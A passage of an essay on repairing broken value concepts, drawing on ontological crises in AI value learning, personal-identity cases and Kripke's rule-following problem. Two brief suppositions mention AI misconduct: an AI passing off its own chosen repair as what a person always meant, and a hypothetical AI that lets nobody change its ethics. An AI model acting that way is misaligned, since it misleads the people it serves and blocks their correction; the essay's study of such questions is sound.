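# Whether a person's past judgments can determine how a broken value concept should be repaired

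## What it means to repair a value concept

A value concept is a concept under which a person cares about something, such as survival, desert or honouring one's ancestors. Value concepts tend to carry beliefs about the world, and a value concept is broken if it presupposes something false or incoherent. For example, many people who want their families to survive have understood survival as the persistence of a soul. If there are no souls, their concept is broken. They may well go on caring, and the natural repair is to replace the broken concept with a sounder one. But several sounder concepts may fit every judgment a person has ever made and still differ on cases that have never come up.

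Questions like this belong to the philosophy of language and to metaethics, the study of the nature of moral and evaluative claims. They also arise in research on value learning, which tries to build AI systems that work out what people want and act on it, because such a system has to respond somehow when a person's values turn out to rest on a mistake. One argument concludes that past judgments cannot determine what should replace a broken value concept, so choosing the replacement is a new decision about what to value rather than a discovery of what the person valued all along. No single author has presented the whole argument, and its parts come from all three fields.

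### How a value can depend on a false belief

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and the philosophy of AI, gave a toy example in December 2012. A robot finds and collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model treats everyday objects as basic and includes roughly high-school physics and some crude psychology for people and pets. Its goals are expressed as a utility function, which scores each state of the world as the model represents it. This works well enough for collecting coins until a prankster "upgrades" the world model to modern particle physics. The utility function requires a list of objects with shapes and colours as its input, but it now receives particles, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

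Nothing in the house has changed. The coins are still under the sofa, and the robot has a better model of them than it had in the morning, but it no longer has a goal that it can apply to anything. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already given the problem its name: an agent's ontology is the stock of things its model contains, and an ontological crisis occurs when a new ontology leaves the old goal without a clear meaning. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep some region of space at a given temperature. Temperature, for this agent, is a matter of how atoms move. In a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the agent can no longer tell which states it wants. (De Blanc also proposed a mathematical method for translating the old goal into the new model.)

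If a change in an AI's ontology makes it crash, people notice. The wiki entry *ontological crisis* warns that the change could instead go undetected until something goes wrong.

Dai thought that people are in a position like the robot's. In everyday life, people treat the self, other people and plain matter as basic, and their values attach to those things. Caring about someone's pain seems to need something like a label on that person recording how much pain they are in, and physics contains no such label. Instead of crashing, people in Dai's account keep the old model and the old values, and use physics only in the limited circumstances where it helps. Dai doubted that this habit would work in a future where minds can merge or exist in enormous numbers of copies.

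The robot's problem is easier in one respect, though, because coins exist. A physicist could eventually specify which arrangements of particles are coins, and the robot could use that description to resume its work. In *Rescuing the utility function*, a 2016 Arbital article, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends carrying values over in this way by default whenever something people value turns out to consist of parts. A physicist could not do the same for souls, because there is nothing to describe. John Wentworth makes the same distinction in statistical terms in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that human values depend on latent variables, which are things that a person's model infers but the senses never observe directly, such as trees or a stranger's happiness. Some latent variables correspond to a pattern in the world that even an alien with a very different model could recognise, and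 "tree" is probably one of these. Others correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy and would not be satisfied by a false belief that they are. An AI could not give this person what they want, because ghosts don't exist.

### The dead ancestors

An easy reply to the ghost example is that if there are no ghosts, then no ghost is unhappy, and nobody needs to do anything. A reader in the online discussion of the problem went further, saying that someone who believes there are no ghosts can still coherently want any that exist to be happy.

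Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, made the case harder in steps. Suppose that a person, like almost everyone they know, tries to make the ghosts of their ancestors happy. This is also how they explain why honesty and diligence matter and why one should not murder one's relatives. Learning that there are no ghosts would then affect nearly everything they care about. Demski pointed out that even this need not be a problem for an AI that wants to help, so long as the person's beliefs already include how they would adjust to the news. An AI that understood them well enough could work out the adjustment. The problem arises when the person has no adjustment that they trust. They would still react to the news somehow, in what they believe and what they do, but they don't now regard that reaction as a guide to what is right. They would first want to think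 carefully about what good reasoning looks like in a world without ghosts.

Demski listed three ways such a person might react, and the discussion of the pointers problem supplies one more. The four responses are:

- Give up every value that rested on the ancestors, and keep the few that never did. Demski's examples of what remains are physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, so long as the dancing is not ceremonial.
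- Go on valuing all the same things, without the ancestors as the reason.
- Go on valuing all the same things under a more abstract notion of making ancestors happy, one that does not require them to be around.
- Keep most of the old values, but revise them in the places where ancestor worship had distorted the person's view of what is valuable.

These responses lead to different lives. Someone who takes the first no longer attaches much value to truth, family or hard work. Someone who takes the last has to work out which of their values they would have come to hold anyway, and two people who agree on every fact about ghosts could answer that differently. Only the third response replaces the old concept with a new one, and it still leaves a good deal open. The abstract notion of making the ancestors happy could be "act as the ancestors would have approved" or "keep going what the ancestors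 built". These conflict for a family whose great-grandfather built up a farm but would have sold it at the first good offer.

### Record, fit and open cases

A repair is a new concept that drops the old concept's false or incoherent presupposition and can take over its role in what the person values. The record is all the judgments the person has made with the old concept, about both particular cases and general principles. A repair fits the record when it matches the person's verdict on every case they have judged, except for verdicts that any repair must give up. An open case is one that the person has never judged and on which repairs that fit the record give different verdicts.

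An invented person, Mara, can show how the definitions work. Mara cares that the people she loves survive, and she has always taken survival to be the persistence of a soul. She does not believe in an afterlife; as she sees it, the soul ends when the person dies. Then she learns that there are no souls. She still wants her family to survive, and three repairs occur to her:

- Same living organism. A person survives as long as that particular human animal stays alive.
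- Same brain. A person survives as long as their brain, or enough of it to support a mind, stays alive and working.
- Continuing memory and character. A person survives as long as there is someone whose memories and character carry on from theirs, in a chain of overlapping stages that allows for gradual change.

The first three rows below come from Mara's record, and the last three are open cases.

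| Case | Same living organism | Same brain | Continuing memory and character | Mara's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her father wakes after an operation under general anaesthetic | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survived |
| Her sister comes home after ten years abroad, much changed | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survived |
| Her grandmother dies of a stroke, and the family buries her | Does not survive | Does not survive | Does not survive | Did not survive |
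| Surgeons move a patient's upper brain into a donor body, while the old body, brainstem included, goes on breathing | Survives in the old body | Survives in the new body | Survives in the new body | None |
| An illness wipes out all memory and character for good, but the brain lives on and supports a mind | Survives | Survives | Does not survive | None |
| A clinic scans a patient, destroys the body, and builds a replica with the same memories and character | Does not survive | Does not survive | Survives | None |

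The definition of fit makes an exception for verdicts that any repair must give up, and Mara's record contains a few. One is her general principle that a person survives exactly as long as their soul persists. She also once agreed, while discussing a ghost story, that if two sisters exchanged souls in the night and nothing else about them changed, each would wake in the other's body. Since a repaired concept makes no use of souls, and only the souls moved, every repair implies that each sister woke in her own body. It would be unreasonable to count this against any particular repair.

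### What a repair is not

Repairing a value concept is different from learning a new fact with an intact one. Suppose Mara hears that her brother's boat has sunk, mourns him, and gets a call two days later saying that a trawler picked him up. The call corrects her belief about what happened to her brother, and her verdict changes from "did not survive" to "survived", but her concept of survival stays the same. When she learns that there are no souls, she discovers that she was wrong about what survival consists in, and no further news about her brother would correct that mistake.

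Repairing a value concept also differs from extending a sound one to new cases, although in both the person's past judgments leave some cases unsettled. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx describes a "value generalization problem". People care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. Dai described a related gap in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* (2019). Even within the familiar picture of the world, people sometimes consult their values and get only "I don't know", as Dai did for scenarios involving unimaginably large numbers of people. Mara's past judgments also don't settle her open cases. But while she believed in souls, she could think that each case had an answer. In the brain transplant, the patient survived wherever the soul went, and if Mara couldn't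 tell where that was, she could attribute this to her own ignorance. Once she stops believing in souls, she can no longer explain her uncertainty that way, because the old concept doesn't determine an answer.

Mara's other option is to drop the value. She could conclude that since nobody has a soul, nobody survives from one day to the next in the sense she cared about, so there is nothing left to want. This is the first of the four responses to the missing ancestors, and it is not a repair because it doesn't replace the concept. The second response is harder to classify. A person who goes on being honest and diligent, with no thought of ancestors, has kept what the old concept supported without replacing the concept itself. That may work when a concept served mainly to justify other values. It doesn't help Mara much, because she wants her family to survive for its own sake and needs some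 way of telling whether they have.

### The argument in numbered steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many incompatible repairs fit the record.
2. No further fact about the person singles one of them out.
3. Where no fact settles a question, someone has to choose the answer.
4. The choice among repairs is evaluative, because a person who adopts one repair values different things from a person who adopts another.

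Therefore, choosing a repair is a new value decision.

Premise 1 is a claim of underdetermination, which means that the available evidence is compatible with more than one answer, whether or not there is a right one. For example, a detective's evidence may fit two suspects even though one of them is guilty. Premise 2 is meant to rule out the possibility that Mara's case likewise has a right answer that the evidence doesn't reveal. The facts it covers include her past judgments, how she is disposed to react to cases nobody has described to her, what is going on in her brain, and what she would conclude after years of careful thought. If premise 2 is true and nothing outside Mara settles the matter either, the result is indeterminacy, which means that no fact of any kind makes one answer right.

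Under premise 3, the absence of an answer means that someone has to choose. The premise leaves open who chooses and whether they notice that they are choosing. For premise 4, suppose that Mara's brother is dying and the clinic in the table offers to scan him. If she has adopted continuing memory and character as her repair, the clinic is offering to save his life, and she should sell the house to pay for it. If she has adopted either of the other two, it is offering to destroy what is left of him and build a stranger who resembles him. She could agree with the clinic about every physical detail of the procedure and still not know whether to sign.

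Someone who wants to avoid choosing without a rule can look for a tie-breaker, a rule for selecting one of the repairs that fit the record. Mara might take the simplest repair, the one that disturbs her existing plans least, or the one she favours after a year's thought. The argument often comes with a further claim that every tie-breaker brings in values, whether from Mara, from whoever wrote the rule, or from an AI that applies it for her. If an AI selected a repair by its own rule, it could tell Mara that this was what she had meant by survival all along, and nothing in her record would contradict it.

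## Why many repairs fit the same judgments

Each of Mara's three repairs makes survival depend on a different thing: a living organism, a working brain, or continuing memories and character. The repairs agree about her father, her sister and her grandmother because everyone she knew happened to have all three while alive and lose all three at death. She has never judged a case in which someone kept some of these and lost others, but her open cases are of this kind.

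| Case | Same organism lives on? | Same brain lives on? | Memory and character carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Mara's record who survived | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone in Mara's record who died | No | No | No |
| Destructive scanning and rebuilding | No | No | Yes |
| Same body, with memory and character erased | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brain moved to a new body (is the person in the new body the patient?) | No | Yes | Yes |

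Each column lists one repair's verdicts. The columns are identical in the first two rows, which cover Mara's whole record except the verdicts about souls that every repair discards.

More judgments of the same kind wouldn't help Mara. If every patient in a medical trial took both drugs or neither, researchers couldn't tell which drug worked, however many patients they enrolled. Similarly, Mara could watch a thousand more relatives wake from an anaesthetic and be no closer to an answer about the clinic.

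Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways. Mara's record contains two of the combinations, and her open cases add three. Of the remaining three, one occurs in hospitals, when a patient's upper brain has died but the body goes on breathing. The other two would require surgery that nobody can perform: moving a brain to a new body and erasing its memories, or replacing the brain in a living body with a copy that has the same memories.

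### Counting the rivals

Suppose a person has k open cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the answer to one never settles the answer to another. There are then $2^k$ ways to extend the person's judgments to all the cases. Three open cases allow 8 extensions, ten allow 1,024, and twenty allow more than a million.

Most of these extensions are gerrymandered, meaning that they draw lines where nobody has any reason to draw one. Imagine that the twenty open cases are scans at twenty clinics that all use the same machine. Of the million or so ways to answer, only two treat the clinics alike. Under all the others, a patient might survive a scan in Lyon and die of the same scan in Turin. (The philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus", a made-up rule that matches addition on every sum a person has done and departs from it elsewhere, is the best-known example of this kind.)

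With only three open cases, we can check all eight extensions. One modest principle is that if a person would survive with only some of the three things continuing, they would also survive with more of them continuing. Two of the extensions break this principle, because in both a person survives the scan, where only memory and character continue, but not the transplant, where the brain continues too.

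The other six all have short descriptions. Three are the repairs Mara thought of. The remaining three are that a person survives if any one of the three things continues, that they survive only if all of them do, and that they survive only if brain and memory both do. If Mara had to answer for all six combinations missing from her record, there would be 64 extensions, 18 of which would respect the principle.

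So the difficulty is smaller than the large numbers suggest, since hardly anyone would take most of the extensions seriously. But the argument requires only two repairs that a sensible person could adopt, that fit the record, and that conflict on something that matters. For Mara, the brain and memory repairs are enough, because they give different answers about whether the clinic can save her brother.

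### What the record does to the odds

Someone might accept all this and still hope that the record makes one repair more probable than another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows when it can. Let B be the hypothesis that Mara's verdicts follow the same-brain repair, and M the hypothesis that they follow continuing memory and character. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{record})}{P(M \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid B)}{P(\text{record} \mid M)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(M)}$$

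The last fraction is the ratio of the priors, which are the probabilities someone gives the two hypotheses before looking at the record. The fraction before it compares how well the hypotheses predict the record. If they predict every recorded judgment equally well, that fraction is 1, and the ratio of the posteriors on the left equals the ratio of the priors.

Suppose that B and M are the only repairs considered, with priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Because people sometimes misspeak, each judgment in the record has a probability of 0.95, rather than 1, under either hypothesis. The whole record of 100 judgments then has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, under both, so the posteriors are still 0.6 and 0.4. If someone else starts with 0.4 for B and 0.6 for M, the same record doesn't change their probabilities either.

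A single judgment about a case on which B and M disagree would be much more informative. Suppose Mara had once judged, firmly and without thinking of souls, that a scanned patient does not survive. That verdict would have had a probability of 0.95 under B and only 0.05 under M. Someone who initially gave B a probability of 0.6 would raise it to about 0.97, and someone who started at 0.4 would raise it to about 0.93. Evidence reduces the influence of priors only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

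Two advisers could therefore know every judgment Mara has ever made and still disagree about the clinic. If each goes with the repair they find more probable, one tells her not to sign and the other tells her to sell the house. They disagree because they have different priors, which must come from something other than her judgments, perhaps from a preference for simple hypotheses.

This argument does not depend on premise 2. Even if some further fact about Mara made one repair correct, a record that is equally likely under both repairs couldn't help anyone identify the correct one.

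### When some judgments have to go

Repairing a broken concept requires discarding some of the person's recorded judgments. This makes it different from completing an incomplete concept, which is like fitting a curve through a set of points. Every judgment is kept, but many curves pass through them all.

In Mara's case these are just her verdicts about souls. When a concept is incoherent, it's often harder to say which they are. A familiar example in ethics grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a pond. Many people are inclined to accept all three of these judgments:

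- (a) It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- (b) It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- (c) There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

If (a) and (c) are true, buying the suit is also wrong, which contradicts (b). Dropping any one of the three restores consistency. A person who drops (b) has to give away a good deal of money. A person who drops (c) has to find a morally relevant difference between the two cases, such as distance. A person who drops (a) may stay out of the water to protect the suit.

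The exception in the definition of fit doesn't cover this case, because every repair must drop at least one judgment but they need not all drop the same one. For a set like this, fit has to mean that restoring any dropped judgment would bring back the contradiction. By that test, all three repairs fit equally well, since each keeps two judgments and drops one.

This increases the number of rival repairs. If a person's judgments contain m separate sets of this kind, there are $3^m$ ways to make the smallest possible cuts, or 243 for five sets, even before considering open cases. Recording how sure the person was of each judgment would reduce this number by ruling out repairs that give up (a), which almost nobody would do. It would help less in deciding between (b) and (c), which many people hold with about the same conviction.

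It can also be unclear whether a verdict should count as evidence. Suppose Mara had seen a film in which a mother and daughter swap bodies, keeping their memories and characters, and had said without hesitation that the mother was now in the daughter's body. Her verdict seems to favour a repair based on memory and character, since the brains stayed where they were. But Mara may have thought that the souls had moved, and taken the memories as a sign of this. If so, a defender of the same-brain repair can say that her verdict rested on a false belief and should be discarded along with it, while a defender of the memory repair can say that the verdict was sound and only her explanation was wrong. Someone who is only extending a sound concept doesn't face this dispute, because no false presupposition has affected the earlier verdicts.

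In discussing the example of a coin-collecting robot, Dai suggested that there might be no acceptable way to carry human values over into a new ontology. People dislike moral arbitrariness, and values that evolution put together piecemeal may not allow any translation principled enough to satisfy them. One reader replied that the problem seemed "severely underdetermined" instead. If the only requirement is that the robot still collect change in its original surroundings, many translations will work, and the reader doubted that adding requirements would ever leave exactly one.

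The drowning child case shows that both worries can apply to the same values. No repair keeps all three judgments, so there are too many requirements. Once a person agrees to drop one, there are three ways to do it, and the judgments don't determine which to choose. The reader's doubt was a hunch, and it is too strong as a general claim, because a requirement to pick the translation with the shortest description would usually leave one answer. The reader may have been right about the requirements that a person's existing judgments already support, and Mara's record doesn't contain a rule about short descriptions.

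### People who exist now

Mara's false belief is religious, but false scientific beliefs can break a value concept in the same way. In *Ontological Crises* (2018), the blogger Peter McCluskey complained that the usual examples have fairly obvious solutions, and he set out to construct one that doesn't. A programmer gives a powerful AI the ethical rule that only people who exist at the present time matter. (McCluskey notes that this is a cruder version of the "person-affecting view" than its more sophisticated defenders hold.) The programmer thinks in terms of Newton's physics, in which the whole universe shares a single present moment. The programmer then dies, and the AI lets nobody else change its ethics. Later, people from Earth settle in other galaxies, and the AI has to decide which of them matter.

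In Einstein's theory of relativity, there is no single present moment. Observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening now, and the disagreement grows with distance. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, two observers passing each other at 30 kilometres a second, roughly the Earth's orbital speed, can disagree by up to about 250 years. A colonist there might already exist according to one observer but not be born for two more centuries according to the other.

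McCluskey lists six ways the AI might respond:

- Use the present as defined by its own motion. Copies of the AI moving at different speeds could then disagree by centuries about whether distant people count yet, while agreeing on every fact. Distant people could even start and stop counting as the Earth rotates.
- Choose one standard state of motion and use its present everywhere. This adds a concept that looks somewhat arbitrary, and some choices might give strange results.
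- Count only people whose birth lies in the AI's past light cone, meaning that light from it could already have reached the AI.
- Count everyone whose birth lies outside the AI's future light cone, meaning that nothing the AI does now could affect whether they are born. This might include an astronomical number of descendants of distant settlers.
- Conclude that there is an objectively correct morality, and that under it the time of a person's birth makes no difference.
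- Conclude that the rule doesn't achieve what the programmer wanted from it, and guess what the programmer would have chosen instead.

The first option seems closest to the criterion the programmer had in mind, and the others give more weight to the reasons behind it. McCluskey claims to have shown only that all six are somewhat counterintuitive, not that any of them is wrong.

The last two options give up the rule instead of repairing it. The first four repair it, and they fit the programmer's record about as well as Mara's repairs fit hers. Light crosses the Earth in a twentieth of a second, so for people on Earth the four agree to within a tiny fraction of a second about who has been born. No judgment the programmer made about people on Earth could have favoured one of them over the others. The concept of the present worked well on Earth, and nobody needed to notice its false presupposition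 until people lived very far apart.

### A split among philosophers

Many philosophers take the rival repairs of survival seriously. In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers and asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere out of new matter. The case is like Mara's clinic, except that the copy is built in a different place. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 35% of the 1,575 philosophers who gave an answer accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives. About 40% accepted or leaned towards death, and roughly a quarter gave some other answer. On a separate question, about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27% favoured survival and 54% favoured death.

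An earlier PhilPapers survey had the first two answers in the opposite order. Carroll (2009), in *Who Are You?*, reported 337 votes for survival and 290 for death among 931 respondents. Neither survey came close to a consensus, and because they covered different populations, the reversal doesn't show that philosophers changed their minds.

The 2020 answers also suggest that Mara's list of repairs is too short. About 44% of respondents favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 19% a biological one, but only 35% thought the traveller survives. One explanation is that some philosophers think a person survives only if memory and character continue through the same brain, and so reject survival by copying. Requiring both brain and memory to continue is one of the extra patterns counted above.

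Philosophers also disagree about desert, another value concept that may be broken. Some people think that nobody deserves blame without a kind of freedom that no physical system could have. If people are physical systems, those who think this can look for another basis for desert or stop believing in it. In the PhilPapers survey, 59% favoured compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine every choice. 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, and 11% thought that there is no free will. Some compatibilists would not call their view a repair, because they think the everyday concept of free will never required freedom from physical causes.

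These divisions are good evidence that the rivals are serious. Philosophers who agree about exactly what the machine does to the traveller's body still disagree about whether the traveller survives, and neither answer is gerrymandered. But a split between people doesn't show that any one person's record fails to determine an answer. One philosopher might have judged by memory and character all along, and another by the body. Each record could then determine an answer, and the two philosophers would have different concepts. Even if 95% of philosophers had answered "death", that wouldn't show that their records determined the answer, because they might all have shared an inclination that none of their earlier judgments required.

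To find out whether a particular record of judgments leaves a choice open, someone has to check whether two serious repairs fit it. Most of the philosophers who answered have now judged the teletransporter case, so it is no longer open for them.

### Rich records

The most natural objection to premise 1 is that real people have judged far more than three cases. By middle age, a person has made thousands of judgments about who is still with them, in hospitals, at funerals, and while reading novels or arguing with friends. They have also held general principles, some of which apply well beyond the cases they have seen. On this view, most possible repairs would conflict with at least one of these judgments or principles.

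The arithmetic supports the objection. If k open cases allow $2^k$ extensions, each new verdict on one of them halves the number that remain, so verdicts on twenty open cases would reduce about a million extensions to one. The number of extensions therefore matters less than whether the person has judged cases on which the serious rivals disagree.

Past judgments sometimes count against one repair but not others. Suppose a car accident destroyed Mara's uncle's upper brain, but his body kept breathing for three years. If Mara was sure throughout that he had died in the crash, her judgment counts heavily against the same-organism repair. It doesn't count against the other two, because both imply that he died.

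Dementia may separate those two less well than one would expect. It damages memory and character while the brain goes on supporting a mind, but Mara's version of continuing memory and character allows for gradual change, so it might count a slowly declining aunt as having survived. People's judgments about dementia also conflict. A niece may visit every Sunday because this is still her aunt, and also tell a friend that the family lost her years ago.

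A single general principle can rule out a repair, but the repair can often be amended to fit the principle. Suppose Mara has always held that nobody can be in two places at once. A clinic that can build one replica of her brother can build two, both with his memories and character. The memory repair would count both as her brother, which conflicts with her principle. Adding the condition that only one such successor exists removes the conflict but makes the repair more complicated. How much the added complexity should count against the repair depends on priors.

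The objection therefore succeeds when a person has firmly judged cases that separate the serious rival repairs, or when the remaining rivals differ only about cases nobody will ever have to act on. The family in the ancestor example may be in that position. Whenever someone offers to buy the farm, they have to choose between the great-grandfather's wishes and his work, and after a few generations their judgments might well show which they care about more. Survival is harder. Few cases in ordinary life cleanly separate a continuing brain from continuing memory and character, and those that do depend mostly on technology that doesn't exist yet. Nobody in Mara's family has been through the clinic's machine, so her judgments about their illnesses and deaths don't cover that case.

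## Kripke's rule-following problem and how far it applies

Mara's past judgments don't cover the clinic, but some other fact about her might. Perhaps she always meant one particular thing by "survive", even though nothing she has said shows which. Premise 2 denies that any such fact exists. The best-known argument for this kind of denial is in Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Its conclusion is that, for any word, no fact about a person makes it true that they meant one rule rather than another that agrees with all their past use. If Kripke's argument works, premise 2 follows, but so do some conclusions that would make the argument about Mara pointless.

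According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke was setting out a problem that had struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and he endorsed neither the argument nor the accompanying solution.

### 68 + 57

Imagine a person who has done many sums, but none with a number as large as 57. (Nobody has added every pair of numbers, so everyone has some limit like this.) They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic objects that they should have answered 5 if they wanted to use "plus" as they had used it before. According to the sceptic, they had always meant a different function, "quus":

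$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Kripke grants that this suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

The sceptic asks whether any fact makes it true that a person meant plus, not whether people can find out what the person meant. She allows the person a perfect memory and complete access to their past behaviour and mind. If they still can't identify such a fact, she concludes that there isn't one. She asks about past meaning only because the two of them need to use words in the present to have the conversation. If nothing made it true last year that the person meant plus, nothing makes it true today either.

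The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) distinguishes two conditions that a fact must meet to answer Kripke's problem. The fact must pick out addition, so that 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57, and likewise for every other pair of numbers. It must also show why the person is justified in answering 125, though philosophers disagree about what this requires.

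Past use doesn't meet the first condition. "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples," Kripke writes in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. All the examples involved numbers below 57, where plus and quus give the same result.

The person might reply that they learned a procedure rather than going by examples. They count out one heap of marbles for each number, push the heaps together, and count the result. The sceptic then asks what they meant by "count". Perhaps they meant "quount", which is the same as counting except when someone has formed the heap by joining two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The person could give a further rule for using "count", but the sceptic could then ask what they meant by the words in that rule.

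Inner experience doesn't settle whether someone meant plus or quus either. Kripke imagines someone who gets a distinctive headache whenever they think of the plus sign. The headache wouldn't help them decide between 125 and 5. A mental picture of two heaps coming together wouldn't help either, since it fits quus as well as plus.

The problem is general, though arithmetic makes the example clear. Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that if someone means horse by "horse", there are infinitely many truths about where the word applies. It applies to horses in Imperial Armenia and to any on Alpha Centauri, but to no cow anywhere. He also argues that the problem extends from words to thoughts, so Mara couldn't escape it by saying that she had the idea of a soul in mind whenever she used "survive". Since she has never made a judgment about an astronaut, the sceptic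 could suggest that her idea was of "quurvival", which is the same as survival except that nobody who has walked on the Moon has it.

### Dispositions

Many philosophers would answer the sceptic by looking at what the person was ready to do. Nobody had asked them for 68 + 57, but if someone had, they would have said 125. On this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to have a disposition to answer with the sum. Kripke raises three objections:

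- Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so there is no answer they are disposed to give. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it departs from plus only for those numbers. All the person's dispositions then fit both functions.
- Dispositions include errors. Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to say that 19 + 19 is 28. If dispositions fixed meaning, this person would mean some other function by "plus", and 28 would be the correct answer. But people like this seem to mean addition and get it wrong.
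- Dispositions concern what a person will do, and meaning concerns what they should do. If someone means addition, they should answer 125, whether or not tiredness or a slip would lead them to say something else.

Philosophers disagree about how strongly to interpret the last objection. Some deny that meaning something by a word obliges anyone to do anything. Boghossian interprets the objection modestly, as the claim that a meaningful word has conditions of correct use and that a theory of meaning should let us work out what they are. A list of what someone is disposed to say doesn't let us do this by itself, because people can be disposed to use words incorrectly.

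### Agreement with other people

With these candidates gone, Kripke's sceptic concludes that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". Kripke thought this conclusion intolerable, and the solution he finds in Wittgenstein avoids it without producing the missing fact. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concedes that, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* puts it, no fact about a speaker's behavioural, mental or social life constitutes what they mean. He asks when other people may say that Jones means addition, rather than what makes it true. They may say so if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. Keeping track of this is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs to know whether the grocer counts the same way they do.

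Critics have doubted that appealing to a community solves the problem. Wright (1984) argued in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* that if the sceptic's reasoning defeats a single speaker's claim to objective meaning, it defeats a community's too. A whole community has also done only finitely many sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further objection, pressed by Boghossian and others. The solution relies on a rule about when to say that someone means addition. But people can comply with that rule only if there are facts about what follows it and what breaks it, and the sceptic denies that there are any such facts.

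Even if the solution works for addition, it doesn't help Mara decide about the clinic. Almost everyone answers 125, so a person who answers 5 stands out. There is no such agreement about whether a person survives being copied. The philosophers in the PhilPapers survey divided fairly evenly over whether a traveller survives the teletransporter, and most people have never had to consider the question. Mara's neighbours might agree more than philosophers do if they share her belief in souls, because they would all say that the patient survives if the soul moves to the replica. But their agreement would rest on the same false presupposition as her concept.

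A community could develop a practice later. Suppose the clinic opens, thousands of people use it, and their families treat the replicas as the relatives they had before. After a generation, someone who refused might seem as odd as someone who says 68 + 57 is 5. George Wilson, one of Kripke's interpreters, holds that what people mean by their words is in general settled only over time, although critics think his view is open to the sceptic's challenge too. If he is right, Mara's grandchildren may have an answer she lacks. But the practice would have grown out of decisions by people in Mara's position, and the first of them couldn't have consulted it.

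### Dispositions under better conditions

Other philosophers think the sceptic dismissed dispositions too early. Simon Blackburn compares a person adding numbers to a fragile glass. The glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before anyone could get it there, so its dispositions cover situations it will never be in. Similarly, Blackburn suggests that the right answer to an enormous sum is the one a person would reach by repeating the procedures they are disposed to use on small ones.

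Jared Warren's reply allows someone to mean addition and still make occasional mistakes. He counts only normal situations, in which the person isn't drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. He also requires the disposition to be stable, so that the ratio of wrong sums to right ones should tend towards zero as the person answers more questions. Warren describes normal situations without mentioning what the person means, so he doesn't assume what he is trying to explain.

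The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out objections to both replies. Boghossian answers Blackburn that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass, whereas a person who could add numbers of any size might need a brain as big as the universe. With a brain like that, they could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say they have that disposition now. Against Warren, the encyclopedia objects that someone could mean a quus-like function and reliably give the sum by mistake. It is hard to see how a description of normal situations could rule this out without mentioning what the person means.

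Suppose Blackburn and Warren are both right about addition. Column addition gives one answer however long the numbers are. To tell whether someone is still alive, Mara checks that they are breathing, recognises their face, talks to them, and notices what they remember. If she did all this after a visit to the clinic, she would find a destroyed body and also someone who remembers the summer the boat sank. She couldn't work out which finding matters more by repeating these checks, because until now the checks had always agreed.

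Warren's test is more promising for Mara. If she considered many clinics with a clear head, her answers might settle on one repair. That would be a fact about her that her record doesn't contain, so it would count against premise 2. But she could be good at using the word "survive" in ordinary life even if her answers never settled. Addition is different, because someone whose answers to sums never settled wouldn't have learned to add.

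### Meaning as a basic fact

Another reply is that the sceptic is wrong to demand a fact about behaviour, experience or dispositions that amounts to meaning addition by "plus". Perhaps no such fact exists because meaning addition isn't made up of anything else. Physicists don't explain electric charge as a combination of more basic properties, but few people conclude that charge doesn't exist. Kripke called this reply desperate because it leaves the state of meaning something mysterious. He also asked how any finite state of a mind could rule out a quus-like interpretation. Colin McGinn objected that the sceptic's argument depends on the premise that meaning is reducible to something else, which Kripke never defended. Boghossian is sympathetic to the reply that meaning is irreducible, though he applies it to the contents of thoughts and not directly to words.

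If this view is right, Mara may have meant the persistence of a soul by "survive", and no further fact was needed for her to have meant this. But her concept then implies that nobody ever survives, so although its meaning is determinate, it can't help us choose between brain and memory.

A defender of discovery would describe the basic fact differently, saying that Mara meant survival, whatever that turns out to be, and that the soul was only her theory of it. Similarly, people who had false theories of water still meant water. If the same is true of Mara, her concept never presupposed a soul and was never broken, so she needs a better theory of survival rather than a repair. The claim that meaning is basic doesn't decide between the two descriptions. Someone would have to show that Mara's use of the word picked out one thing, as the use of "water" did. The candidates in her case include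 an organism, a brain and a chain of memories.

### Going on without interpreting

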